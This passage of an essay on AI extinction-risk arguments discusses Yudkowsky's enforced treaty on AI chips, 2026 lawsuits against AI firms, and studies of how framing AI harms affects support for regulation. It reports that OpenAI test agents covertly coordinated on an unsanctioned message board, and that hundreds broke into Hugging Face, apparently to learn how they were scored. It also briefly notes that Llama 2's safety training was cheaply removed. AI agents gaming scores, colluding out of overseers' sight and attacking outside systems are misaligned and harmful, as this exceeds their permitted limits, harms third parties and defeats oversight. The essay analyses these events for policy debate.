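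The first two steps are the later form of the technical diagnosis, in which the main difficulty is instilling a goal rather than stating it. The third is a forecast, close to his 2008 view that the first powerful machine would decide the outcome. The fourth is a claim about the industry, and it separates him from people who blame companies. He writes that Google would replace Demis Hassabis if Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go elsewhere. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed.

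Yudkowsky bluntly criticizes the people in charge. Musk has said that a superintelligence that values truth would keep humans alive because they are useful for producing truths, and Yudkowsky takes the lack of outcry over this plan as proof that the field is immature. He thinks the industry selects for founders who don't see difficulties, since anyone who could be talked out of groundless optimism would not be running an AI company. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong had expected something similar of governments. But the case for a treaty doesn't depend on blaming founders, because a wiser founder would quit and be replaced by someone less wise.

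The proposed treaty would gather the specialized chips needed for large AI systems into a limited number of data centers, where they would run only under international supervision. This would give inspectors something to look for, which answers one of the strongest early objections to a ban. Yudkowsky wants a treaty rather than a local law because he thinks the level of regulation should depend on whom a product can harm. If it endangers only its willing customers, he would by default leave the matter to them and the company. If it might harm people nearby, like cigarette smoke, cities and countries can set different rules. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, it is a matter for international negotiation.

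In 2008 he considered any strategy that needs everyone's cooperation impossible, but the new proposal "has to be effective everywhere". He now points to nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s some people thought only a world dictatorship could stop them from spreading, but the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on limiting them despite hating each other. He would also have the treaty's members destroy an illegal data center with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. Unlike a voluntary agreement, an enforced one can work even if a country refuses to cooperate, provided the members are strong enough and willing to fight. But enforcement also makes the treaty much more dangerous. He doubts that North Korea, for example, would answer an airstrike on an illegal data center with nuclear weapons, and the risk of the treaty depends heavily on whether he is right.

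Yudkowsky's claim that stopping one company changes nothing is also too strong, since he concedes that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would delay the end slightly, though by less than 5 percent. Stopping a company that is well ahead of its rivals would gain roughly the time they need to catch up, which researchers could use. Partial measures can also be expanded. When people proposed a national ban on new data centers, Yudkowsky told them that a superintelligence abroad could kill them just as easily. They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

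After that experience, he wrote that politicians can be a lot more sensible than "angry libertarian literature" had led him to believe. This is slight evidence that he once preferred research not only because of the diagnosis but also because he distrusted politics.

### The companies in court

On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen, an American consumer group, filed lawsuits in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to *Claims Journal*, the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

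Four days later, California sued OpenAI over an incident in July. OpenAI's agents had been taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the attack in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the testers scored them. Both explanations of the danger fit the case. The agents pursued their score in a way nobody wanted, as the technical diagnosis predicts, and they could do so only because the company had failed to isolate them.

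In Stone's terms, causing foreseeable harm is carelessness, not a blameless side effect. After sixty years of warnings, some of them from the companies' own leaders, a developer can hardly say that nobody saw the danger coming. The technical diagnosis is thus some of the nonprofits' best evidence. As it becomes better established that builders can't reliably control these systems, it becomes harder to excuse a builder who runs one with weak safeguards.

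But the two ideas are hard to combine in court. Anyone who claims that safeguards were inadequate can be asked what adequate ones would have been. For the break-in, a plausible answer is better isolation. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows of an adequate safeguard for a superintelligence, so on his view a duty of reasonable care would amount to a duty not to build one. The nonprofits' demand comes close to that, but California's allegation concerns a single attack and does not depend on such a duty.

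Yudkowsky's objection also applies less to a lawsuit than to an attack on one firm, because a judgment against OpenAI would be a warning to every other company that does business in California. It would have little effect on developers in countries where American courts can't collect damages, so a treaty would have to cover them.

### Did the field's own writing change?

One study measured how discussion changed inside the field, using 884 posts about AI risk and alignment from LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. The posts covered the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. The researchers read a small sample closely and identified two ways of describing the danger. "Abstract" posts discussed future machines that cause a catastrophe through their own agency, such as the paperclip maximizer. "Tangible" posts discussed harm that people could do with existing systems, such as writing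 malware. A program then compared every post with 32 example sentences of each kind and assigned it to the closer match. Its labels matched the researchers' joint verdict on 85 percent of 40 test posts.

The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5 percent before the release to 39.5 percent after it. Among the posts that the program had classified with more confidence, there was a moderate shift of about 0.41 standard deviations toward the tangible end. The change around the release of GPT-4 was smaller, at 0.29. Most authors wrote posts of both kinds, so the forum did not split into two camps.

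This is good evidence that attention moved toward existing systems, but weak evidence that blame moved toward companies. The people blamed in the tangible posts are mostly those who misuse AI, and the study had no separate category for corporate conduct or racing. One of its model examples is by people who had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 with a single graphics processor and less than $200. The study classes this as misuse, but a reader might equally blame Meta for releasing the model in a form that anyone could alter. Even after ChatGPT, about 60 percent of the posts were still on the abstract side. Comparing two years also can't distinguish regular members who changed their minds from newcomers who arrived with different concerns.

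### Does blaming companies win support for rules?

Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In a survey of 1,320 people in June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 68 percent held this view, up from 65 percent a few months earlier. Among Republicans, 58 percent did. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of almost 6,200 people, found that most supported penalizing AI companies for harms. Neither survey shows why people hold these views, or whether a particular account of the danger would strengthen them.

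Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages might move people to act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four short messages at a time, over 15 rounds, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each round. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Messages about jobs did best overall, and those about children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last.

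The method forces people to choose between messages, so it ranks them well, but it can't show that even the top message would get anyone to sign a petition. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. The test showed that extinction is a poor rallying cry, but it didn't measure whether corporate wrongdoing is a good one, because company conduct was not among the six themes. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, which suggests that a vivid harm without anyone to blame may not lead to political demands.

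The most direct test of blame is *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues. It found that people tend to blame individual "bad actors" who use AI rather than the companies that make it, and so underestimate the need for regulation. It recommends describing AI as an issue of power, in which a handful of companies control the technology and profit from it. Its researchers ran three online experiments with a total of 7,867 American adults, randomly assigning them to read a short message or no message, then asking about bias in AI, support for policies and other matters.

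FrameWorks Institute tested two versions of a message about AI bias, comparing each with a group that read nothing. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 1.75 percent higher among people who read that AI echoes society's biases, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It was 6.5 percent higher, a statistically significant difference, among people whose version added that AI also echoes the interests of the powerful. FrameWorks did not report a test of one version against the other, so the evidence that mentioning power made the difference is weaker than it looks from the two numbers. That round also included 14 messages and several outcomes, and with so many comparisons a few are likely to look significant by chance.

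More importantly, these numbers measure beliefs, not support for regulation. The surveys asked about policies such as letting citizens sue companies whose AI products cause harm, but the institute did not publish those results. Its evidence that the power frame makes people think of regulation comes from interviews with 50 people before and after they read a message, without a comparison group. At least one version of the message already called for holding corporations accountable, so some people may have been repeating what they had just read. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, nevertheless states flatly that the power frame increases support for regulation, without giving figures. That may be true, but nobody has yet shown it with these experiments.

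Other research gives some support for blaming the powerful. *UK Compass*, a British study of opinion on AI, reports that reining in "billionaire tech power" was the only frame it tested that appealed to both Green and Reform voters, who agree on little else. In the United States, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present harms, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face break-in, and ending with future catastrophes. Conservative and liberal focus groups both responded well to this order. The samples were small, but the result fits the ranking in Trippenbach and colleagues' test.

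Campaigners who follow this advice may weaken the original argument. The FrameWorks Institute suggests telling people that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are", and its researchers found that this calmed fears of a machine takeover. But the early writers' argument never required consciousness; Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, for example, had no mind.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over everyday harms will produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. They admit that the anger could instead lead to symbolic measures like age limits on chatbots. Age limits might protect children from careless companies, but even a careful company could still build a machine whose goals it could not specify.
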